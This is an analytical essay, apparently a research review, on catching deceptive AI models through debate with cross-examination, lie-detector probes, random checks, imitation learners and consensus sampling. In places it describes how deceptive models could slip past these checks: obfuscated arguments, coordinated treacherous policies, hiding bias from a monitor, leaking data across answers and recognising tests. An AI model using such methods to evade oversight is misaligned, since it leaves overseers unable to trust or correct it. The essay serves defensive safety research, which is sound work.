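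These results concern claims that no consistent set of answers can support. They don't cover coherent falsehoods about the world. The pump could have been ordered on Monday, so two well-prepared copies could falsely say it was and answer questions about it without ever contradicting each other. The colouring test works because the examiner already knows which points are connected. If the provers supplied the map, they could leave out one connection, choose a valid colouring of the false map and pass every round. To catch them, the examiner would have to check the map against something other than their answers.

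Legal cross-examination has a similar limit. *Higher-Order Evidence and Legal Cross-Examination* (De Benedetto and Peruzzi, 2026) argues that its main goal is higher-order defeat, which means giving the court a reason to stop trusting the witness's testimony. If a witness contradicts herself about where she stood, the jury has less reason to believe her description of the robber but learns nothing new about what the robber looked like.

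### Questioning an earlier copy in a debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to get true answers from AI systems that know more than their examiner. Two debaters defend different answers to a question, and a judge picks the winner. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes tests in which people debated physics problems before human judges. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one.

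The judge can't follow the whole argument, so the debate narrows it. Each debater supports an answer with several smaller claims. The debate then moves to one disputed claim, and then to one of the claims supporting it, until the disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle. A dishonest debater can exploit this by using a word in two senses. Suppose it says there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It supports this by claiming that three lie between 0 and 5, and two between 5 and 10. It lists 2, 3 and 5 if its opponent disputes the first claim, and 5 and 7 if its opponent disputes the second. It has counted 5 twice, but the debate follows only one of the claims, so the judge never sees both lists.

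Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by adding cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater. Later in the debate, the opponent can question the copy and quote its answers to the judge. The copy has no information about which claim the debate went on to examine, so its answers can't shift the statement's meaning to suit that claim. In the example, the opponent would ask the copy whether "between" includes the end points. If it does, the two ranges overlap and their totals can't be added; if it doesn't, the first range contains only 2 and 3, and the second only 7.

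The copy might try to avoid committing itself by answering at random. Suppose it answers yes 60% of the time. If the opponent restarts it from the same saved state and asks the same question ten times, the answers will all match only about 0.6% of the time. If any differ, the opponent can show the judge two contradictory answers. The probabilities multiply because the restarts differ only in their sampling.

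Cross-examination therefore stops a debater from changing the meaning of its claims to suit the point under attack. In theory, it also extends the problems debate can settle from those a computer can solve with reasonable memory to those with exponentially long proofs. Adding a second prover to a single-prover system gives the same gain for a similar reason, because the saved copy acts as a second prover that has no access to the questions put to the first.

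To know which questions are worth asking, the opponent also has to guess what the copy will say. This is easiest if both debaters run on the same weights, so the similarity between copies helps the honest side. But a dishonest debater then has an incentive to make its saved copies agree with one another while keeping them unpredictable to its opponent, which is another copy of the same model.

Barnes and Christiano found another strategy that cross-examination does not stop, which they call an obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater builds an argument so long, and with so few flaws, that neither debater knows where the flaws are. One of their examples uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The honest debater can prove that it has prime factors with a mathematical test that doesn't reveal them. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no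 prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which one to dispute.

Questioning a saved copy doesn't help, because the dishonest debater doesn't know the factors either. It has no second version of the facts that its answers could contradict, and it can truthfully say that it knows of no error in either claim. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and one flaw, and each round of debate halves the part in dispute. An opponent who knows where the flaw is will reach it in ten rounds, but one who has to guess which half to dispute will reach it, on average, in only one of 1,024 debates.

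Barnes and Christiano thought that a judge might see through the factoring example, because finding factors is obviously harder than running the test. But they could construct less obvious arguments of the same kind for all the physics questions they studied, and they had no general solution. Theorists have since designed a form of debate that avoids the problem, assuming roughly that small errors in judging individual steps would not change the conclusion.

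### Asking models about their lies

Experiments on language models have used much simpler questioning than these theories allow. In 2023, Pacchiardi and colleagues followed each suspected lie with the same 48 yes/no questions, all unrelated to the lie. The questioning was not adaptive, but it tested whether a model behaves differently after lying. Twenty-four questions were about lying, such as whether lying sometimes feels good, ten were factual, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia, and 14 had no clear answer, including one in an invented language.

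The most obvious question, whether the model had just lied, was useless because GPT-3.5 never admitted to lying. Other questions gave weak evidence. In one dataset, when asked whether its previous statement was accurate, a lying model said yes 73% of the time and an honest one 95% of the time. A "yes" therefore multiplies the odds that the model has lied by 0.77, and a "no" multiplies them by 5.4.

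Many weak signals can add up to a strong one, but multiplying these ratios across 48 questions would be valid only if the answers were conditionally independent. Pacchiardi and colleagues instead used logistic regression, which weights each answer and converts the total into a probability. The weights are fitted to complete sets of answers, so they can allow for answers that tend to occur together. The method still relies on future liars answering in a similar pattern to those in the training data.

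On new questions, the detector separated GPT-3.5's lies from its honest answers almost perfectly. In role-playing scenarios that gave a model a reason to lie without telling it to, such as selling a breed of dog prone to illness, the detector ranked a random lie above a random honest answer 76% of the time. When models lied by agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion, the figure was 42%, worse than guessing, but it rose to 74% when the detector used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of just the answers. The researchers tried having a second model interrogate the suspected liar, which is closer to real cross-examination, but this worked less well, and they did not pursue it far. These models are now long out of date.

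In 2026, Cooney and colleagues tested a version of the detector on newer models and compared it with two probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The first, which they call the Apollo probe, reads the activity while the model answers. The second reads it while the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing scores 0.50. The table also gives the chance that a method ranks a random lie above a random honest answer.

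| Detector | Accuracy, prompted lies | Accuracy, trained lies | Ranking, prompted lies | Ranking, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

In the columns for prompted lies, the prompt contained an instruction or some other pressure to lie. In the other columns, the researchers had trained the model to hide something, such as its belief about the user's gender. All three detectors did much worse on these 13 trained models, which were all based on two closely related versions of Qwen.

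The Apollo probe's accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, but its ranking of answers did not. This suggests that the probe still picked up a useful signal but that its alarm threshold was wrong. Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold so that about 1% of ordinary answers would raise an alarm. Finding a better one requires known lies of the right kind, which an examiner doesn't have for an unfamiliar model.

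They also tested whether the detectors had failed because of the training or because of the subject of the lies, by prompting models to hide the user's gender instead of training them to. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did badly, so these methods had trouble with this kind of lie in general. The "Did you lie?" probe reached an accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted models, so training probably caused its failure on the trained ones. An examiner therefore cannot assume that detectors that miss the same lies fail for the same reason.

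A fourth detector, in which GPT-5.5 Pro read each model's chain of thought, scored 0.82 on the trained liars. But the researchers had kept only training examples whose reasoning showed the hidden belief, which favours a detector that reads that reasoning. They also did not train any model to evade the detectors, though a deceptive model might learn to.

Direct questions can also produce false confessions. When the researchers asked an ordinary copy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B about hidden goals and similar secrets, it answered 17% to 27% of the questions by confessing to things nobody had trained it to do.

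Hopkins and colleagues compared ways of asking in their 12 settings. On new types of lie, larger models without extra training often did better than the fine-tuned detectors. Simply asking Qwen3-235B about its own transcripts gave a ranking score of 0.98 to 0.99. Gemma-3-27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the type of lie and the wording of the question, and smaller models scored close to chance.

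Models of all sizes were better at spotting a lie when the researchers asked whether the AI in a transcript had lied than when they asked "did you lie?" Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a role may avoid breaking character, and that the third-person question takes it out of the role. If so, an examiner should show the transcript to a fresh copy and present it as another AI system's, because a model that lied in one conversation has some tendency to keep lying in it. The fresh copy still has the same weights, so this would do little to counter a disposition to protect other copies. The models in these tests also had no evident reason to cover for anyone.

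The high scores for Qwen3-235B are also easier to achieve than they look, because the transcripts often contained the pressure that caused the lie, such as a system prompt threatening to delete a chess program that played too well. A reader who sees that threat and then a bad move can easily guess that the bad move was deliberate. If a model had a hidden goal from training, the prompt would contain no such clue.

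### The shortage of known liars

Smith and colleagues raise a more basic objection to all these experiments. To test a detector, researchers need examples they know are deceptive and others they know are honest. They argue that nobody yet has enough such examples for strategic deception, in which a system deliberately causes a false belief to achieve something. They say the problem affects follow-up questioning as well as probes.

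One of their cases is a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained in 2025 to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned to hide its bias from the monitor, or it may have learned to describe applicants of some nationalities harshly by reflex, without any awareness of why.

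Cross-examination would not easily show whether the model knows about its bias or has only a reflex. Suppose an examiner asks whether nationality affected a summary, and the model says no. That is a lie if the model knows about its bias, but it may be an honest mistake if the model has only a reflex. Varying the applicants' nationality would prove that the bias exists in both cases, so it would not distinguish them. To do that, the examiner would have to change what the model believes about the monitor and see whether its summaries change.

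Researchers can avoid part of the difficulty by studying lies in general, whatever the model's reasons for telling them. They can also take labels from the chain of thought, train models to deceive, collect examples from ordinary use, or hope that detectors developed on simple lies will work on complex ones. Smith and colleagues consider all of these worthwhile but insufficient. Studying lies instead of deception, for example, still requires knowing what the model believes, and a prompt can change those beliefs.

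Cooney and colleagues point out that the search for better examples is circular. To prove that a test model is lying, researchers have to show that it believes something other than what it says, which is itself a form of lie detection. They can therefore only include liars whose beliefs they can already detect in some setting. This matters a great deal for the product bound, because deceivers whose chance of detection is close to zero are the most likely to be missing from any collection of known liars. Detection rates measured on such collections will tend to be too high, and researchers can't tell from the data by how much.

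Vrij did not have this problem in the restaurant study, because he knew which pairs had really eaten lunch. The colouring test doesn't have it either, since its bound covers every plan that two provers could follow, including plans nobody has observed. An examiner who could put a question about a model's conduct into that form would not need a collection of known liars. But an examiner can't turn the question of whether the purchasing agent ordered a pump on Monday into a claim that contradicts itself without a fact that the agent doesn't control.

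## Bounds that treat deception as one coordinated policy

An examiner of AI models can look for guarantees like the one in the colouring test, which covers every plan the two provers could have made. To do so, the examiner must work out how likely a whole policy is to escape detection, rather than how likely a single answer is.

### From answers to policies

A policy is a rule that takes everything an instance has seen and gives a probability for each answer it might produce next. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) defines a policy in much this way and lets the probabilities depend on the whole history, so a single policy can be honest for a year and then lie on one particular day. A policy also covers any number of copies, because it fixes what each copy will do with the input it receives.

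The quantity to bound is the largest value of

P(undetected harm | the model follows policy π),

where π can be any policy that the examiner has not ruled out. Using the largest value instead of the average means that the examiner doesn't have to guess how common each kind of deceiver is. In the earlier example with one uncatchable deceiver in twenty, the average chance that a hundred lies all escape was 5.4%. The largest chance is 100%, and it would still be 100% if only one deceiver in a million were uncatchable. It falls only if the examiner finds evidence against the uncatchable policy itself.

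Tests provide evidence against some deceptive policies. Suppose an examiner has a 5% chance of catching each lie, and a hundred answers have raised no flags. A policy of lying in all hundred answers had only a 0.6% chance of producing this record, while a policy of lying in ten of them had a 60% chance. An examiner who discards any policy with less than a 1% chance of producing the record would therefore discard the first policy but not the second.

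More answers to the same prompt add little evidence about the whole policy, because they all test the same part of it. If a thousand copies receive one prompt and none gives a particular false answer, the policy probably gives that answer to that prompt less than 0.3% of the time. But this result provides no bound on the policy's behavior with any other prompt. A model that lies only to users called Alice would pass the test unless the prompt contained that name.

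### Random checks against known truth

An examiner can sometimes supply the independence that the model's answers lack. Suppose the purchasing agent reports the date of every order, and its manager can find the true date by looking up the payment at the bank. After each report, the manager uses a random number generator to decide whether to look. The chance of a check is always *p*, the draws are independent, and the agent can't see or predict them. If the agent has fixed in advance which *k* reports will be false, the chance that the manager checks none of them is

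(1 − *p*)^*k*.

This is the same formula as the product bound, but *p* now comes from the manager's generator and not from how well the agent lies. The bound holds even if the lies come from copies with the same weights or fit together into a perfect cover story. It also holds if the agent knows *p*, as long as it doesn't know the draws.

An agent that decides as it goes along whether to lie again does no better, because earlier draws carry no information about the next one. Its chance of telling *k* lies without being caught is at most (1 − *p*)^*k*.

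With *p* at 5%, a hundred lies all escape 0.6% of the time, but a single lie escapes 95% of the time. If no check has found a lie, the manager can rule out 90 or more lies at the 1% level, whether the agent has made a thousand reports or a million. The number of checks does grow with the number of reports, and a million reports would require about 50,000 checks.

Limiting the number of lies does not limit the harm that one lie can do. An agent that keeps lying gets 19 false reports past the manager, on average, before a check finds one. If each costs the company $500, the expected loss is $9,500. But an agent might lie only once, about a $10 million payment, and the manager would have to check 99% of such reports to keep the chance of missing that lie down to 1%.

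The manager can save work by checking larger orders more often than smaller ones. If the company will accept an expected loss of $1,000 from any one lie, it needs to check a $2,000 order with 50% probability and a $100,000 order with 99% probability. Small orders still need some checks, because otherwise a policy could tell any number of small lies at no risk.

These bounds require a way to check the agent's statements against the truth. The bank's records show when the agent paid, but not whether it delayed because the supplier's website had failed, so random checks of the payments put no limit on false excuses. A check that misses one lie in ten at random weakens the bound only slightly, because it reduces *p* by a tenth. But if the check always misses one kind of deception, such as true but misleading statements, it is useless against a coordinated policy, which can use that kind exclusively.

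### Copying a person who can be trusted

Even when nobody can look up the right answer, there may be a person whose conduct is acceptable. Cohen and colleagues study a system, the imitator, that learns to imitate such a person, the demonstrator. The imitator can either act by itself or hand the decision to the demonstrator and learn from the result.

The imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator's policy, each weighted by its probability. Some candidates may be treacherous, meaning that they predict the demonstrator accurately for a long time and then, at a strategic moment, predict a harmful action to get the imitator to take it. The treacherous candidates are not marked in the list.

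Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to that action, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then ranks the candidates and keeps a leading set. A candidate belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading candidate gives it:

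P(imitator takes action *a*) = the minimum of π(*a* | history) over the leading set.

When the candidates disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1. The imitator uses the remaining probability to query the demonstrator.

Suppose three candidates in the leading set have equal weights. One accurately models an honest purchasing manager, and the other two have coordinated to get a fraudulent invoice paid.

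| Action | Honest model | Treacherous model A | Treacherous model B | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order from the usual supplier | 70% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Order from another supplier | 29.9% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Pay a fraudulent invoice | 0.1% | 60% | 60% | 0.1% |

If the imitator averaged the three models, it would pay the invoice 40% of the time. Under the minimum rule, it pays 0.1% of the time and queries the manager 59.9% of the time. The manager might also pay the invoice by mistake, which brings the total to about 0.16%. A thousand more treacherous models with the same plan could not raise the minimum above the honest model's 0.1%. They could only lower the minimums for other actions, which would make the imitator query more often.

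A query also lowers the treacherous models' weight. If the manager orders from the usual supplier, the honest model's weight rises from 33% to 54%, because it gave that action a 70% chance and the treacherous models each gave it 30%. If the treacherous models had given the fraud a 100% chance, one query would have eliminated both.

The protection disappears if the honest model drops out of the leading set. With α at 1% and weights of 60%, 39.5% and 0.5%, the third candidate is out. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays in the set forever with a probability of at least

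1 − α / (its starting weight).

If the true model starts with a weight of one in a million and α is one in a billion, the bound is 99.9%. The theorem assumes that the true model is on the list. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is often unrealistic, since any computer model of a person will differ from the person. They also concede that they can offer no general guidance on estimating the starting weight.

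They illustrate the method with a travel agency that recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. At each step, one client may ask for a recommendation, and the demonstrator chooses four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the demonstrator says yes with a probability of one-third, two-thirds or 1, so there are 3^12 (531,441) possible models. A client leaves if the recommendations no longer fit what they want.

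Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator queried the demonstrator an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients ask for a recommendation on three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator queried on roughly 4% of requests. The example shows how fast the imitator learns, but it doesn't test how the imitator handles betrayal, because none of the candidates was designed to betray anyone.

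The proven limit on queries is far weaker than this performance. Cohen and colleagues show that if one cubes the query probability at every step and adds up the results, the expected total is at most

(number of actions) × (24/*w* + 12) / α³,

where *w* is the true model's starting weight. The total is finite, so queries must become rare in the end. But the restaurant example has 17 actions and α is 10^−14, so if all the models start with equal weights, the limit is about 2 × 10^50. A run of 32,768 steps can't produce a total above 32,768, so the theorem puts no useful limit on the number of queries in that run. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α³ unfortunate and do not know whether a better proof could remove it.

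### How many queries treachery could force

Michael Cohen presented the result in a 2021 post called *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The inner alignment problem is that training may select a model that performs well but pursues a goal of its own. Much of the discussion under the post was about whether the method would need too many queries to be practical.

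One commenter described a hard case with *N* decisions and *N* candidate models, only one of which is correct. At one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the wrong candidates recommend the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, one wrong candidate predicts that the right action would be catastrophic, and the rest agree with the correct model. The imitator can't tell the decisions apart, so it has to query the demonstrator every time. A million candidates would require a million queries, and a realistic list would be far longer.

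Cohen agreed that the number of queries could grow at least this fast, and said that the bound he had proved was worse. But he found the case preposterous in the real world. Most wrong candidates simply predict badly, and he expected a typical early observation to eliminate at least half of those that started with more weight than the true model. Twenty halvings reduce a million candidates to about one. The slow phase, in which each query removes one candidate, would begin only when nearly all the remaining rivals were treacherous ones, predicting well on purpose. The number of queries would then depend on the weight of these candidates relative to the true one.

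Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI safety, sketched an algorithm that makes this precise for a demonstrator who never acts randomly and has two possible actions. Let ε be the most weight that treacherous candidates could have at the start, and δ the least that the true model could have. The algorithm discards every candidate lighter than δ. It acts without a query if the weight behind one action exceeds the weight behind the other by more than ε, since the treacherous candidates can't account for such a lead, or if all the remaining candidates agree. At first, each query removes about half of the remaining weight. After that, each removes at least one candidate with a weight of at least δ, so the total number of queries is roughly

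log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

If ε is 1% and δ is 0.001%, the second term is 1,000 and the first is negligible.

The commenter who had raised the problem accepted that this settled the simple case, but thought that ε/δ could be enormous. If designers weight each candidate by the length of its shortest program, each extra bit halves the weight. In models a trillion bits long, it would not be surprising if the intended model needed 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one. The ratio would then be about 2^100, or 10^30.

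Cohen guessed the opposite, that the true model should be simpler than a treacherous one. A treacherous model has to work out what the demonstrator would do and also decide when to betray, so the part that works out the truth should be simpler than the whole. The commenter replied that a part of a program can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. A treacherous model might find such a compressed description of a human. Neither could show that the other was wrong. Cohen pointed out that even if a single treacherous model had far more weight than the true one, a single query could still stop its betrayal. A large ratio requires many queries only if it comes from many treacherous models that betray at different times.

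### Whether they would spread out their betrayals

Cohen doubted that treacherous models would choose different times. The imitator needs only one query to expose a thousand models that betray at the same step, but a thousand queries if each betrays at a different step. In the second case, its operators might lose patience and raise α to reduce the number of queries. That would help the treacherous models still waiting, but not those that had already revealed themselves. Cohen therefore compared spreading out to a public good, which benefits the group but which no member has a reason to provide. He also expected many models to choose the same moments because some are better for treachery than others.

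The commenter objected that a competent treacherous model would avoid betraying at a moment when a query was nearly certain. The commenter argued that if the operators can make a billion queries and there are more than a billion such models, some opportunity among the best few billion must be open to at least one of them. Cohen answered that this gets the order of events wrong, because the models make their predictions first and the imitator queries in response to their disagreement. On his account, a treacherous model cannot find a moment when its betrayal would go unnoticed while the honest model is in the leading set.

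Another participant suggested that the models might help one another because their interests partly overlap. A treacherous model might prefer a takeover by another treacherous model to having the operators shut the whole system down. Cohen thought this possible but uncommon, because a world arranged by a random treacherous model would probably be worth as little to the others as one arranged by humans.

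Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, asked why deceptive models would fail to coordinate. Cohen replied that they act once, have no causal contact and can't reward or punish one another, and that a model that defects gains as much from the others' restraint as one that also holds back. Hubinger pointed out that some possible models would cooperate whether or not their reasons made sense. He described a group that copies the true model perfectly until it holds so much of the weight that the imitator no longer consults the true model. The group then betrays all at once, with no limit on the harm.

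Cohen replied that this never happens if α is low enough, and that it happens quickly if α is too high. That is because a candidate gains weight relative to the true model only when it gives a higher probability to what the demonstrator actually does. Perfect imitators give the same probabilities as the true model, so they never gain. If the true model and 99 perfect imitators each start with 1% of the weight, each still has 1% after any number of queries. With α at 0.1%, the true model is in the leading set from the start and stays there. With α at 2%, only 50 of the 100 tied candidates fit in the set, so the true model may be missing from the start.

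Imitators that make risky predictions can overtake the true model by luck, but they rarely do. Cohen noted that 1 divided by the true model's weight does not rise on average, whatever the other candidates predict. If the true model's weight starts at *w*, the chance that it ever falls below α is therefore at most α/*w*, which gives the theorem about the leading set. This bound holds even if the imitators coordinate.

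The discussion left two practical difficulties. The first is that ordinary training produces one neural network, not a weighted list of candidates, so there is usually nothing to take a minimum over, and running many candidates for every decision could multiply the computation needed. The second is that stopping to ask for help is safe only if waiting is safe. Treacherous models could do damage just by disagreeing if that made many systems stop at the same moment.

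### Sampling where several models agree

In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) start from several finished models instead of one learner's list of candidates. They assume that at least *s* of *k* models are safe, without knowing which. The others may be unreliable or hostile, and may coordinate in any way. The method is meant for harms that inspection can't reveal, such as a message hidden in an ordinary picture, so it compares the probabilities the models give to an output instead of examining the output.

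In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random and draws an answer from it. It then asks every model how probable that answer was, and accepts the answer with probability

(average of the *s* lowest probabilities) / (average of all *k* probabilities).

If it rejects the answer, it tries again. After *R* failed rounds it abstains, which means that it returns nothing.

For example, two safe models and one unsafe model might choose among the same three purchasing actions, with *s* set to 2.

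| Action | Safe model A | Safe model B | Unsafe model | Average of the two lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order from the usual supplier | 70% | 50% | 5% | 27.5% |
| Order from another supplier | 29.9% | 49.9% | 5% | 17.5% |
| Pay a fraudulent invoice | 0.1% | 0.1% | 90% | 0.1% |

The last column gives the chance that a round ends with each action. With five rounds, the algorithm pays the fraudulent invoice about 0.2% of the time and abstains 5% of the time. A model chosen at random would pay it 30% of the time.

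Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk is never more than *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models, which is 0.5% in this example. The proof covers every possible set of harmful outputs, so nobody has to define harm in advance, and it doesn't assume that the models are independent. The guarantee applies to one prompt, but an examiner can bound the risk over many prompts by adding up the bounds for each one. If the risk per prompt is at most 5 in a million, the risk over a thousand prompts is at most 0.5%, however the failures are correlated.

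The method is closely related to the imitator's minimum rule. With *s* = 1 and a single round, the algorithm outputs each answer with the lowest probability that any model assigns it. It abstains with the remaining probability, whereas the imitator would query its demonstrator.

Abstention is the main drawback. Kalai and colleagues measure the overlap between safe models by finding the lowest probability that any of them gives each answer and adding these up. If two of three models are safe and have an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining after *R* rounds is at most 0.9^*R*. Getting this bound below 1% takes 44 rounds, which also raises the limit on risk to 44 times that of the safe models. The overlap may be high for a yes/no question, but it can be tiny for long texts because two honest models rarely give similar probabilities to the same thousand words.

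Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images in a small experiment that they describe as a sanity check. For each of 30 prompts, one of three sources hid a made-up credit card number in its images, and a decoder could recover the number from every one of those images. Consensus sampling with *s* = 2 never returned such an image. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could be as high as 12%. The two ordinary sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely, whereas independently developed models would not.

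Three weaknesses matter for deception in particular. First, the algorithm does little to block a falsehood that safe models often produce by mistake, because its limit is a multiple of the rate at which they produce it. Second, a policy can spread a leak over many answers. With four rounds, an unsafe model can leak at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information per answer. The hidden card numbers were 67 bits long, so the guarantee doesn't prevent 29 answers from together leaking a whole card number. Third, some attacks make many models fail together. A hidden trigger has to be in more than *k* − *s* of the models to defeat the algorithm, but Kalai and colleagues note that jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) often work on models from several developers.

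*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) presents a follow-up algorithm, *Reliable Consensus Sampling*, that keeps the rejected answers. In one version, a coin toss after the last failed round decides whether to abstain or return one of them. This version abstains less often, but it can return answers that the original algorithm would have blocked. Suppose there is one round, the coin is fair, and one of three models always gives a harmful answer that the other two would never give. The original algorithm never returns that answer, but the version with the coin returns it one time in six, because there is a one-in-three chance of drawing from the harmful model and then a one-in-two chance that the toss decides against abstaining.

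### Why copies cannot supply the honest member

Both methods need at least one honest member, either a true model in the imitator's leading set or a safe model among those that the algorithm samples. If all the models are copies of one deceptive model, there is no honest member. The copies all assign the same probability to any given answer, so the average of the lowest probabilities equals the average of them all. Consensus sampling then accepts the first answer it draws and never abstains. The minimum rule also fails because the copies never disagree, so the imitator never makes a query.

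Setting *s* higher than the actual number of safe models is also dangerous. Suppose two of the three purchasing models are unsafe and each assign a 90% probability to paying the fraudulent invoice, but *s* is still 2. The average of the two lowest probabilities is now 45%, and the algorithm pays the invoice about 80% of the time within five rounds. With *s* set to 1, it would pay the invoice only 0.4% of the time but would abstain 59% of the time. Kalai and colleagues point out that when *s* is 1, hostile models can force the algorithm to always abstain by giving zero probability to anything the safe model would choose.

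Neither method can show that at least one member is honest. Models from different developers are better candidates than copies, but they share many errors, and nobody has measured how often they would share a disposition to deceive. Random checks against known truth work even if every copy of every model is lying.

### The objection that real models are weaker

A bound on the worst policy may be too pessimistic to use. The set of all policies includes one that recognises every test, never contradicts itself and tells a single lie when it would do the most harm. Real models are much clumsier. GPT-5 invented a second refrigerator to support a false temperature reading, and current agents often fail at tasks they can do on other attempts. If a developer has to assume a perfect deceiver, no amount of behavioural testing will justify using a model, even an honest one. In the restaurant example,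 too, the theoretical limit was far above what happened in practice.

The objection is weaker against random checks, where a guarantee that covers every policy requires only the work of checking. It is strongest when one lie can do great harm and nobody can look up the truth.

An examiner can then assume the worst policy that a model could plausibly carry out. Suppose the examiner has a large pool of test questions with known answers, draws 100 at random and puts each to a fresh copy. If a deceptive model can't always distinguish tests from real use, it will lie on some of the questions. A policy that lies on at least 10% of the pool has at most a 0.9^100, or 0.003%, chance of passing all 100 tests. Multiplying the probabilities is valid even for coordinated policies, because the examiner draws the questions at random. But a policy that lies on 1% of the pool passes 37% of the time, and one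 that recognises every test always passes.

The result depends on the assumption that a deceptive model would lie on at least 10% of the pool, which is a claim about the model's abilities that the tests can't confirm. If the examiner thinks there is a 2% chance that the model is deceptive and lies on less than 10% of the pool, the chance that it is deceptive and passes could be just over 2%. Nearly all of that comes from doubt about the assumption, so asking another thousand questions would hardly reduce it. Better evidence about whether the model recognises tests would help more. GPT-6 Astra's frequent remarks that it might be in a test make the 10% hard to take for granted, though they don't show how accurately it can tell tests from real use. An assumption that was reasonable for one model may be wrong for its successor, so the examiner has to justify it again for each model.
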